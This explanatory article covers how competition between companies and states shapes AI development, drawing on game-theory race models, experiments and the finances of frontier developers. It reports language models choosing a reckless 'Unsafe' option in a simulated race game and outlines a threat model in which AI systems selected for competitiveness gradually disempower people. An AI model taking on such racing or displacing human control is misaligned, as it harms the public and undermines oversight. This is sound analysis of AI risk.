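# Competition among companies, states and people, and how it could lead to competition among AI systems

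## What does it mean to call competition the setting in which AI develops?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that once needed a human mind, such as writing, programming, planning or driving. Companies build most of these systems, governments fund and buy them, and people use them at work and at home. All three face competition, which here means any situation in which several parties want something that not all of them can have. Companies compete for customers, governments worry about other governments' armies and industries, and job applicants compete for the same jobs.

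Calling competition the setting in which AI develops means that the speed of a release, the amount of testing before it and the number of decisions people hand over to AI depend heavily on what rivals do, and less on what any one developer would choose if left alone. A more speculative claim builds on this and holds that rivalry among people could produce AI systems that compete with one another, and eventually with people.

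Economists usually count competition as a good thing, with good reason. A bakery that charges too much loses customers to the bakery across the street, so prices fall toward cost and both bakers look for something better to sell. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) mostly warn about rivalry between companies, but they grant that it can give consumers more useful products. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Farmers, logistics workers and baristas act mostly out of self-interest, and as a result a stranger can reliably buy coffee.

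Competition also limits what any one actor can do to everyone else. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) imagines a single laboratory that discovers how to build human-level AI and keeps rivals from appearing by selling it to everybody at a fair price. The story ends well only because the laboratory's researchers are trustworthy and power does not corrupt them. Hendrycks thinks this outcome is highly improbable. Anyone who wants less competition over AI therefore has to explain who could be trusted with the power that a lack of rivals would give them.

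### Two firms and a table

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, shows concisely how competition can go wrong. Suppose firms A and B are each about to release an AI product. Each can test it fully, which takes months, or release it early. The numbers below are invented profits, with A's before the comma and B's after it.

| | B tests fully | B releases early |
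|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A releases early** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests, A earns 3 by testing and 4 by releasing early, because it reaches the customers first. If B releases early, A earns 0 by testing and 1 by releasing early. So A does better by releasing early whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release early and earn 1 each, though they would have earned 3 each if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Its only Nash equilibrium is for both to release early. In a Nash equilibrium, no participant can gain by changing only their own choice.

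In practice, standards tend to slip gradually. One firm cuts testing from six months to five, its rival cuts to four, and so on. This is a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers a standard because its rivals do, though all would prefer that none did. Firms that expect to compete many times can avoid this if each keeps to a standard for as long as the other does.

If buyers distrust an untested product when a tested one is available, a firm that releases early alone might earn 2 instead of 4, with the other payoffs unchanged. A would then do better to test if B tests (3 against 2), but would still do better to release early if B does (1 against 0). This is a coordination game with two Nash equilibria, one in which both firms test and one in which neither does, and A's choice depends on what it expects B to do.

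In the coordination game, a believable assurance is enough to get both firms to test, since neither gains by breaking its word. In the prisoner's dilemma both gain by breaking it, so somebody has to change the payoffs, for example with a fine of 2 on every early release. In the original table, releasing early would then earn 2 against a rival that tests and −1 against one that does not, and testing would have a higher payoff in both cases. People who disagree about AI races often disagree about which game AI developers are playing, which is a question of fact.

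The numbers so far include only the firms' profits. A faulty product may also hurt people who never bought it. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit of someone's choice that falls on others and so plays no part in the choice. Suppose each early release costs the public 3. The firms still release early because their own profits haven't changed, but the total for society is now −4 (profits of 2 minus public costs of 6), instead of the 6 it would be if neither firm released early.

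Competition can also have positive externalities. If the choices are instead "keep the price high" and "cut the price", and the payoffs stay the same, the sellers face the same prisoner's dilemma, but their customers benefit when they cut prices. A pact between companies to test longer and a pact to fix prices therefore have the same form, because both let rivals escape a prisoner's dilemma. Whether the public should welcome a pact depends on who the competition was harming, which is one reason why "competition is good" and "competition is dangerous" are both poor general rules.

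### Harm without a culprit

In the prisoner's dilemma, neither firm wants the outcome and neither makes a mistake. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) made this possibility the basis of what it calls a structural perspective on risk. Discussion at the time mostly sorted the dangers of AI into misuse, where somebody intends harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, both political scientists, objected that these labels direct attention to the last step before the harm. Their historical example is the European railway network of 1914. On one prominent reading, its interlocking timetables made mobilization a fast, all-or-nothing decision and so helped to bring on the First World War, even though the trains ran as designed. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

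AI can change the incentives people face. For example, better sensors and data processing might let one state find another's hidden missiles and submarines, and a state that fears losing its power to retaliate has a reason to escalate first in a crisis. Existing incentives can also change how people build AI. When an Uber self-driving car killed a person in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Later investigations, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, showed that the car had detected the victim in time for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

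On the structural view, unlike the others, replacing the person who made the last decision would often hardly change the risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. In the table, putting a scrupulous manager in charge of firm A costs the firm its profit and leaves firm B's untested product on sale.

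It is less clear how well the real cases fit. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite Ford and Boeing. Under pressure from imported cars, Ford planned the Pinto for production in 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing, hurrying to match Airbus, sold an airliner with inadequately tested control software that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people. Competitive pressure preceded the harm each time, but a jury found Ford liable, and Uber's engineers knew what they were disabling. Most companies have rivals and few have disasters like these, so competition can be only part of the explanation.

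### The reply that people choose

The opposite view also has a long history, which the political scientist Allan Dafoe described in a 2025 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours. From the 1960s to the 1980s, writers such as Langdon Winner and Jacques Ellul treated technology almost as a force with its own direction. A later generation of historians and sociologists, the social constructivists, studied how particular inventions came about. They found people with ideas and interests, many dead ends, and no sign that the bicycle had to look the way it does. People who think this way see "our rivals will do it anyway" as an excuse, and believe that describing AI as inevitable takes away citizens' chance to imagine it differently.

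Dafoe's answer is that the two camps were studying different scales. Researchers who look closely see individual decisions, while those who look across centuries see trends. He proposes that rivalry links the two. Constructivists liked to say that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe adds that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". A group can ignore a useful invention until another group uses it to gain an advantage.

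His test case is Japan. In Dafoe's telling, the Tokugawa government brought the country's gunsmiths together, paid them not to make guns, and kept to a feudal order for more than two centuries. In 1853 the American commander Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. About fifteen years of upheaval followed, and then deliberate modernization. Japan had a real choice, but only until a stronger outsider decided to end it. A single case that Dafoe picked for its clarity cannot show how common this is. Milner and Solstad study how states adopt technology more systematically in *Technological Change and the International System*. They argue that when states compete, fear of attack or coercion makes leaders more willing to adopt policies that speed up the spread of new technology. That supports a claim about states in general, but a particular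 government may still have had plenty of room to refuse.

Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbors, and that nobody there designs housing policy for fear of invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a good deal, but said that warnings about losing ground to an adversary still influence domestic politics. His British example was the power supply, which stayed local until the Second World War, when the cost became excessive and the country adopted more of a national grid. Earlier in the interview, he had said that much of competition's effect comes from people anticipating a threat and acting before it arrives, much as an engineer tests a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a plane. He also acknowledged that if people race because they expect a race, a constructivist can fairly say that the belief causes the race.

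As the table shows, beliefs about the rival change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, because releasing early is better for a firm whatever its rival does. In a coordination game, those beliefs determine the outcome, so a trusted person or a credible public promise can change what both firms do. Whether structure or choice matters more therefore depends on the payoffs and on how much slack a competitor has before rivals catch up. Dafoe's own career reflects both structure and choice. In the same interview, he explained his move to the AI company Google DeepMind partly by the influence that key individuals have at pivotal moments in history.

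### From machines as successors to machines as competitors

The idea that machines might take part in an evolutionary contest is almost as old as Darwin's theory. *On the Origin of Species* appeared in 1859, and *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the subject, finds perhaps the first published analogy between biological and technological evolution in a passage by Asa Gray from 1860. In 1863 Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, sent a Christchurch newspaper a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. He proposed that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals, because people keep and improve the machines that serve them. "We are ourselves creating our own successors," he wrote. He thought people had already begun to depend on machines, and he called for every machine to be destroyed. If this was impossible, he added, human servitude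 was already under way.

That letter already contains much of the later argument. Butler also made an important qualification, that machines still needed people in order to reproduce, and that until this changed the interests of the two were inseparable. But the letter does not discuss rivalry among people. Butler's machines gain ground because they are useful, not because people fear what others are building.

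The philosopher Nick Bostrom made competition central in his essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). It described futures in which unchecked evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organization while gradually eliminating every kind of being that people care about. Bostrom argued that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this. Dafoe's paper *On Technological Determinism* (2015) then added a mechanism from history, the military and economic rivalry in the Japanese example. In 2023, Hendrycks combined these ideas and applied them to AI. He argued that competition leads companies and states to hand over decisions to AI systems, and that the systems that help them compete best are the ones that spread.

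That argument involves three situations that the phrase "AI race" tends to blur. Competition over AI is a contest to build, own or control the technology, as when two companies offer the same engineer a job. Competition through AI is a contest in which people or organizations use AI systems to compete with each other, as when two applicants for the same post each have a chatbot polish their cover letter. Competition between AI systems is a contest in which the systems themselves choose how to act against each other, and gain or lose resources, use or copies depending on the result. For example, two online shops might let software set their prices. Each program tracks the other's price and responds overnight without involving its owner, and an owner whose program loses money replaces it with a better one.

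A job applicant reads the letter and decides whether to send it, but the shops' programs choose the prices, and a shop owner may never see the individual changes. The shops also show that AI systems can compete with each other as part of ordinary competition between people, who still own the programs and bear the losses. Automated systems have reacted to each other on a far larger scale. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, as Hendrycks and colleagues describe it, a feedback loop between trading algorithms wiped out a trillion dollars of share value within minutes, though the market soon recovered.

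Spelled out, the path from human rivalry to rivalry among AI systems has five steps:

1. People, companies and states compete over AI and through it.
2. To keep up, they delegate, which means that they hand AI systems decisions as well as tasks.
3. Where several rivals have delegated, their systems meet and choose moves against each other.
4. People keep and copy the systems that do well, so the traits that helped those systems become more common. This is selection.
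5. If AI systems outdo people at more and more kinds of work and decision, people lose income and influence to them, a process that Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment.

No step guarantees the next. A company can delegate its pricing to an AI system and keep a veto, and two systems can compete without either gaining anything from the result. The step from contest to selection has drawn the most direct objection. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine* that people select AI systems with foresight, as they do when breeding domestic animals, and can select for docility and obedience even in a ruthless market. They think the danger arises only if AI systems come to reproduce and compete without human supervision.

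## When does racing lead developers to accept more risk?

Two AI developers may be in a prisoner's dilemma, a coordination game or no conflict at all, depending on payoffs that nobody can observe directly. Philosophers and economists have built models that derive these payoffs from more basic quantities, such as how much a developer gains by coming first and how much danger it adds by hurrying. Researchers have also had paid participants and language models play the same simple race.

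### One winner and one decision

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI and only the winner's AI matters. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and µ, then picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Because precautions slow a team down, its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

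Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to the team, where e is enmity. But with n evenly matched teams, it would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain, εse/µ, equals the loss, ε/n, when s = µ/(en). In the Nash equilibrium, all teams choose this level, or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Adding teams or increasing enmity lowers the safety level. A larger µ raises it, because differences in capability then matter more to who wins, relative to corner-cutting.

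Knowledge makes the race more dangerous. Take teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, so that capabilities vary over a range twice as wide as the advantage from dropping every precaution. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues then give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

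A team that knows it is weak compensates by taking more risk. If every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and it can take precautions equal to its lead divided by e, which measures how much the teams dislike a rival winning. If it took more, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. The winner of a close race therefore takes few precautions, even when both leading teams are very capable.

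Two of these patterns have exceptions. When enmity is low and corner-cutting matters a lot, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, though complete ignorance is still safest. And if teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger when µ is large, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took big risks.

The bigger limitation is that the teams all choose once, at the same time, so none can respond to a rival speeding up, or slow down to see whether the rival will do the same.

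### Slowing down together and slowing down alone

In September 2026, as leaders of AI companies were calling for slower development, the economists Fudenberg and Koh published *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which examines when profit-seeking firms would choose pacing without a government forcing them to. Pacing means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up. In their model, firms can respond to each other at every moment.

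Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and each firm's capability is the running total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and of the institutions that deal with AI, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, which is the rate at which a disaster strikes if none has struck yet. The hazard may grow as the leading firm moves further above the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

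Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate exp(aA − bB), where a > b > 0. Profit rises with the firm's own progress and falls with its rival's. If both progress equally, both firms' profits grow at the rate a − b. The firm discounts future profits at a rate r.

In the simplest case, the hazard is constant above the threshold, and two firms start level with each other, exactly at the threshold. If both pace, they move at speed g and their profits grow at g(a − b) with no danger. The future is then worth 1/(r − g(a − b)) to each firm per unit of current profit. If both race, profits grow at the full rate a − b, but the hazard acts like extra discounting, so the future is worth 1/(r − (a − b) + hazard) per unit of current profit.

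If a − b = 0.1, g = 0.5 and r = 0.15, pacing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10. With a hazard of 0.02, racing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.1 + 0.02), or about 14.3, and with a hazard of 0.1 it is worth 1/0.15, or about 6.7. Racing is worth more than pacing only when the hazard is below 0.05.

This compares joint payoffs, meaning what each firm gets if both behave the same way. It is not itself the equilibrium condition, which asks whether one firm could gain by changing its plan alone. Fudenberg and Koh proved that the answer falls into three regions:

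| Hazard | What can be an equilibrium | With a = 0.3, b = 0.2, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Racing only | Below 0.05 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Above (1 − g)a | Pacing only | Above 0.15 |

If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, the model uses an effective hazard instead, which is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

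A firm that slows from speed 1 to speed g gives up profit growth of (1 − g)a. If its rival also slows, the firm regains (1 − g)b, so slowing together costs each firm (1 − g)(a − b). In this example, the lower cutoff is also the point where the joint payoffs cross, because a firm that races can always earn at least as much as it would if both raced. The upper cutoff depends only on a, because a firm that slows while its rival keeps racing regains nothing.

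At a hazard of 0.1, then, the joint payoffs do not determine whether the firms race. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, both may race and get 6.7 each, although they would get 10 each if both slowed down, because neither gains by slowing down alone. With a = 0.12 and b = 0.02, the difference a − b is the same, but the upper cutoff drops to 0.06 and racing is no longer an equilibrium. Firms are more likely to get stuck in a race that hurts them both when they earn their money largely at each other's expense.

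Even a small loss from slowing down can keep a leader racing. In one example from Fudenberg and Koh, with different numbers, if the leader slows down until its rival catches up and the rival races throughout, the leader ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit. That is about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start.

At a hazard of 0.02, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together, so trusting each other would not change their choice. Yet if time runs in years, racing at a constant hazard of 0.02 means a 45% chance of disaster within 30 years. The firms accept this risk because they don't count everyone else's losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that did count them would pace in more cases.

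Faster safety work helps, partly because firms give up less growth when the safe speed is close to the maximum speed. In the example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the lower cutoff from 0.05 to 0.01 and makes pacing possible even at a hazard of 0.02. Patience also helps when the hazard grows with distance, because a patient firm gives more weight to the dangerous later stages of a race. But if the leader is already far above the threshold, it keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave the firms in danger for too long.

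### Is it safer to know how far a rival has come?

Developers use and improve models internally before they release them, so a rival may see progress only after a delay. Fudenberg and Koh added a fixed delay between building a capability and deploying it, during which the other firm cannot observe the capability. A firm that secretly stops pacing can build a lead of (1 − g) times the delay before its rival reacts, and it keeps that lead even if the rival races from then on.

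Firms cannot sustain pacing below the lower cutoff, however short the lag, but they can sustain it above the upper cutoff at any lag. Between the two, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. With the values used in the table and r = 0.15, the longest lag their formula allows is about one year at a hazard of 0.06 and nearly six years at 0.1. Secrecy therefore does the most damage where the case for pacing is already marginal. They conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator follow their research.

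Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risk when they know each other's capabilities. Their result differs from the earlier advice because of when the teams learn this. They find out who is ahead and then make a single irreversible choice, so a leader mainly uses the information to judge how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. The two firms in the later model learn about each other while they can still retaliate, and the prospect of retaliation restrains them. A developer that expects to release many more AI models is closer to those firms' situation, but more openness could make a developer less careful if it thinks the next breakthrough will settle the race.

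### Prize or shared danger?

Racing developers might go faster than they would jointly choose because each wants to beat the others to a commercial prize, and because each bears only part of the danger it creates. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure how much each factor contributes.

The model covers the period between the arrival of an AI that automates machine learning engineering and the arrival of one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. In the main scenario they spend half, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If they all follow the rule that maximizes their joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to about 6%.

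Gan expresses the difference as a hurdle, the reduction in cumulative hazard that would make a company accept one more month of delay. The hurdle is 0.25 percentage points under the common rule, where it reflects only impatience, and about 8.3 points for a racing company. Of the racing company's hurdle, 0.25 points again come from impatience, and 0.5 from counting only a third of the danger it adds. The remaining 7.5 arise because each month saved improves the company's odds of winning the prize.

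| Situation | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Companies race | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 12% |
| A common rule binds all of them | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the hazard externality is removed first, so that each company counts the full danger, removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. The average over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other's effects. When a company counts only a third of the danger, every private reason for haste, including the prize, has three times as much weight relative to the danger.

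In a second scenario, where racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second, or 44% on average. By that average, the contest is the smaller cause in this scenario, though it was the larger cause in the first.

None of these numbers comes from observing companies. The 75% is from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend exactly half their computing power on research, and notes that this choice largely determines the contest's share of the hurdle. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below roughly 12%, the calculation no longer works, because impatience and the hazard externality alone lead companies to spend more than half.

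The results on partial measures are more useful than the exact percentages. If one of the three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow only part of the way, from 50% to 35% of their computing power. Risk falls from 75% to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as when the rule binds all three. Extra safety work also loses some of its effect, because the companies respond to it by moving faster. If all three raise its share of computing power from 5% to 25%, risk falls only to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% under a common rule with the same safety work.

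Gan finds that companies would also slow to the common pace if they all immediately published every capability finding. None could then get ahead, and each company's research would advance a shared frontier whose full danger it faced. Real companies publish late and selectively, and foreign rivals can read what they publish, so this result is more useful for understanding what drives the race than for stopping it.

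### People in a race

All these models assume that decision-makers calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave. Of the 471 participants recruited online, 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other participant.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a game lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

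Choosing the faster option, Unsafe, exposed players to a possible setback only if they won or tied. The setback wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Its probability was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, depending on the group. Players who lost the race kept their small earnings from each round.

A maximum risk of 0.3, which the experimenters did not use, shows how the game can become a dilemma. These are a player's average earnings if both players stick to one choice throughout:

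| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player always Safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Player always Unsafe** | 85.1 | 47.6 |

Two Safe players split the prize and earn 1 point in each of nine rounds, for a total of 59 points each. A lone Unsafe player would earn 121.6 points without the risk, but the risk lowers the expected score to 70% of that, or 85.1. Two Unsafe players would each earn 68 points without the risk and can expect 47.6 with it. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because each player does better by choosing Unsafe whatever the rival does, yet both would do better if they both chose Safe.

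With everything else fixed, the game is a dilemma only when the maximum risk is between about 0.13 and 0.515. Below that range, two Unsafe players earn more than two Safe ones. Between about 0.515 and 0.921, it is a coordination game, in which each player's best reply is to match the rival's choice. Above about 0.921, Safe is the best reply to either choice. The level of 0.1 is therefore below the dilemma range, and 0.6 and 0.9 are in the coordination range.

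Always choosing Safe works less well when rivals can switch between Safe and Unsafe during the race. A player who chooses Unsafe once and Safe from then on beats an always-Safe rival by half a step, at little risk. Fernández Domingos and Han found that, with such strategies available, always choosing Safe was not an equilibrium at any of their three risk levels. At the 0.9 risk level, the only equilibrium was to start with Safe and then copy the rival.

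The participants responded little to risk. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time at a maximum risk of 0.1, 56% at 0.6 and 56% at 0.9. Two predictions the experimenters made before collecting data failed: that participants would be more cautious at 0.9 than at 0.6, and that their general taste for gambling would matter. The higher rate at 0.1 is hard to interpret because the experimenters added that group later and it had a different mix of nationalities. South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% of the group at 0.6.

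Players' choices depended much more on what their rival did. In the main analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The link was weaker in the analysis planned beforehand. When the player's own last choice was Safe, the odds rose by only about a third, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The pattern fits a game in which playing Safe benefits a player only if the rival does too, and it suggests that one Unsafe choice can lead to others.

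The paper's title comes from its finding about falling behind, but the experiment gives stronger evidence that people match a rival's recklessness. Players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each additional step a player was behind. But that estimate was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. After a player had chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappeared or even reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in how falling behind related to risk by exploring the data after their planned tests had failed, and they describe them as associations, not causes.

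### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 a team that included both experimenters ran the game with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares the models with the human participants. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

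The averages don't show how differently the models responded to risk. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in nearly every decision at the lowest risk level and in almost none at the highest. GPT-5-nano chose it in between 12% and 15% of decisions at all three levels. Pham and colleagues grouped players by their sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. If several companies took advice from copies of one model, their strategies might therefore vary less than those of companies run by human managers.

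Instructions strongly affected the models' behavior. The researchers told each model that the executive it represented had one of six attitudes to risk, from most cautious to boldest. Going from the first to the last raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, a measured taste for risk had predicted almost nothing. The rates without such instructions are therefore a poor guide to how a model would play for a company that told it to win.

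It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. When they gave it the worked-out consequences of each choice, its Unsafe rate rose from 52% to 61%. Larger models may well do better, but a model can make plausible moves without weighing speed against risk.

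### Beyond two firms

If two firms promise to hold back and one breaks the promise, the other knows who did it and can punish that firm by racing. When there are five firms, racing also hurts those that kept the promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the firm that is furthest ahead, so it seems that a single firm outside an agreement could undo the restraint of all the others.

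Gan finds that two companies would race by putting 11% of their computing power into research, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Three would put in 50%, with a 75% chance. Four or five would put in all the computing power they don't use for safety work, with an 81% chance. These figures assume that the industry's total danger at a given research share does not depend on the number of companies. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, companies may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

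Experiments have not yet settled whether having more rivals leads to more risk-taking. Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so even these modest differences may have little to do with the number of rivals.

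The two-firm model also simplifies the safety threshold by assuming that it rises at the same rate whatever the firms do. Real developers carry out much of the safety research themselves and can cut it when a rival gets close. The model also omits customers and regulators, who might punish a reckless firm. Rivalry between states needs separate models.

Perhaps the most important omission is disagreement about the danger. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms have the same knowledge of the hazard, but real developers differ widely about it. Suppose, in the example with a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, that one firm puts the hazard at 0.02 and the other at 0.1. The firm with the lower estimate would break any agreement to pace, because it expects to earn more by racing. The other firm would prefer that both slow down, but if its rival always races, its best choice is to race too.

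## What has rivalry between companies done to AI development?

Race models reduce a company's reasons to hurry to one or two numbers, but a company that sells shares to the public has to explain those reasons at length. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an S-1, the prospectus that US law requires before such a sale. Its closest competitor, OpenAI, said in June that it had filed paperwork too, but it has put off its listing until at least 2027, so most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from its executives and investors.

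Both are frontier developers, organizations that build AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. They compete for customers, investors, computing power and staff, and to build models that speed up their own research.

### Where the hurry comes from

Customers can leave an AI company quickly. Many of Anthropic's large clients have no long-term contract, and two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). More than 80% of its revenue comes from models no more than six months old, partly because customers upgrade when a better Claude comes out, according to Azhar's *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (2026).

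OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the first half of 2026 "pretty rough" in an interview reported in Perez's *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*. He admitted that OpenAI had not been part of the conversation about AI agents that write software, a market where Anthropic was winning business. In the third quarter, OpenAI's annualized revenue grew by 70%, while Anthropic's growth slowed sharply.

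Developers also can't charge a premium for a new model for long. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models trail the best models that developers charge for by only about four months. If that is right, a developer has roughly four months to charge extra for a new ability before something similar is available for much less. OpenAI made a fivefold price cut in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September.

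Investors also watch model launches. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI was hurrying to secure commitments before Anthropic's listing, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). One said OpenAI's pitch was that its growth had accelerated after it released GPT-6 Astra.

The heaviest pressure probably comes from the cost of computing power, or compute. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, while a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace would be about $68 billion. The company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it is not about to run out of money, but it does have to keep growing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that the company's infrastructure costs are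 largely fixed while its customers mostly pay for what they use, and that it warned investors slow growth could leave it short of cash.

Ordering too little compute is expensive as well. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on $5 billion of compute it had to buy at short notice and at much higher prices, according to the German article *Anthropic-IPO*. So a developer has to guess years ahead how much it will sell, and then needs models good enough to sell that much.

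There is less evidence about the effects of competition for staff. Anthropic had only about 5,300 employees in September 2026, or one for every $6.6 million of annual revenue, so losing a few key people could hurt the company. The need to keep staff doesn't always push a company to move faster, since some of the researchers it most wants to keep may leave if they think it is careless.

Companies are also competing to build a model that does AI research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI systems improve their successors, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. OpenAI has announced that it is building an automated AI researcher too. If each model helps build the next, a lead of a few months could grow by itself, making the competition more like the single decisive race that Armstrong and colleagues modeled.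 *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that Anthropic also warned investors that this kind of research might make its models advance faster than its safety work.

### A code red and a missing safety report

In December 2025 OpenAI declared an internal "code red" in response to Google's new model Gemini 3, as Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* noted that week. The code red is evidence that competition made OpenAI hurry, but its effect on safety is much less clear, because a company can move engineers from side projects to its main product without skipping any tests.

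The public can also gain when companies react to their rivals. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its latest internal model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics. It had started the attempt after seeing online rumors that Anthropic had already succeeded, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*.

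The week of the code red, the Chinese company DeepSeek released v3.2, a model it said was only slightly behind the best American ones. The system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests, did not mention any safety testing before release. DeepSeek published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone could download the model and remove its safeguards, and DeepSeek could not take it back. Transformer wrote that v3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but that skipping the tests, if DeepSeek had done so, was extremely irresponsible.

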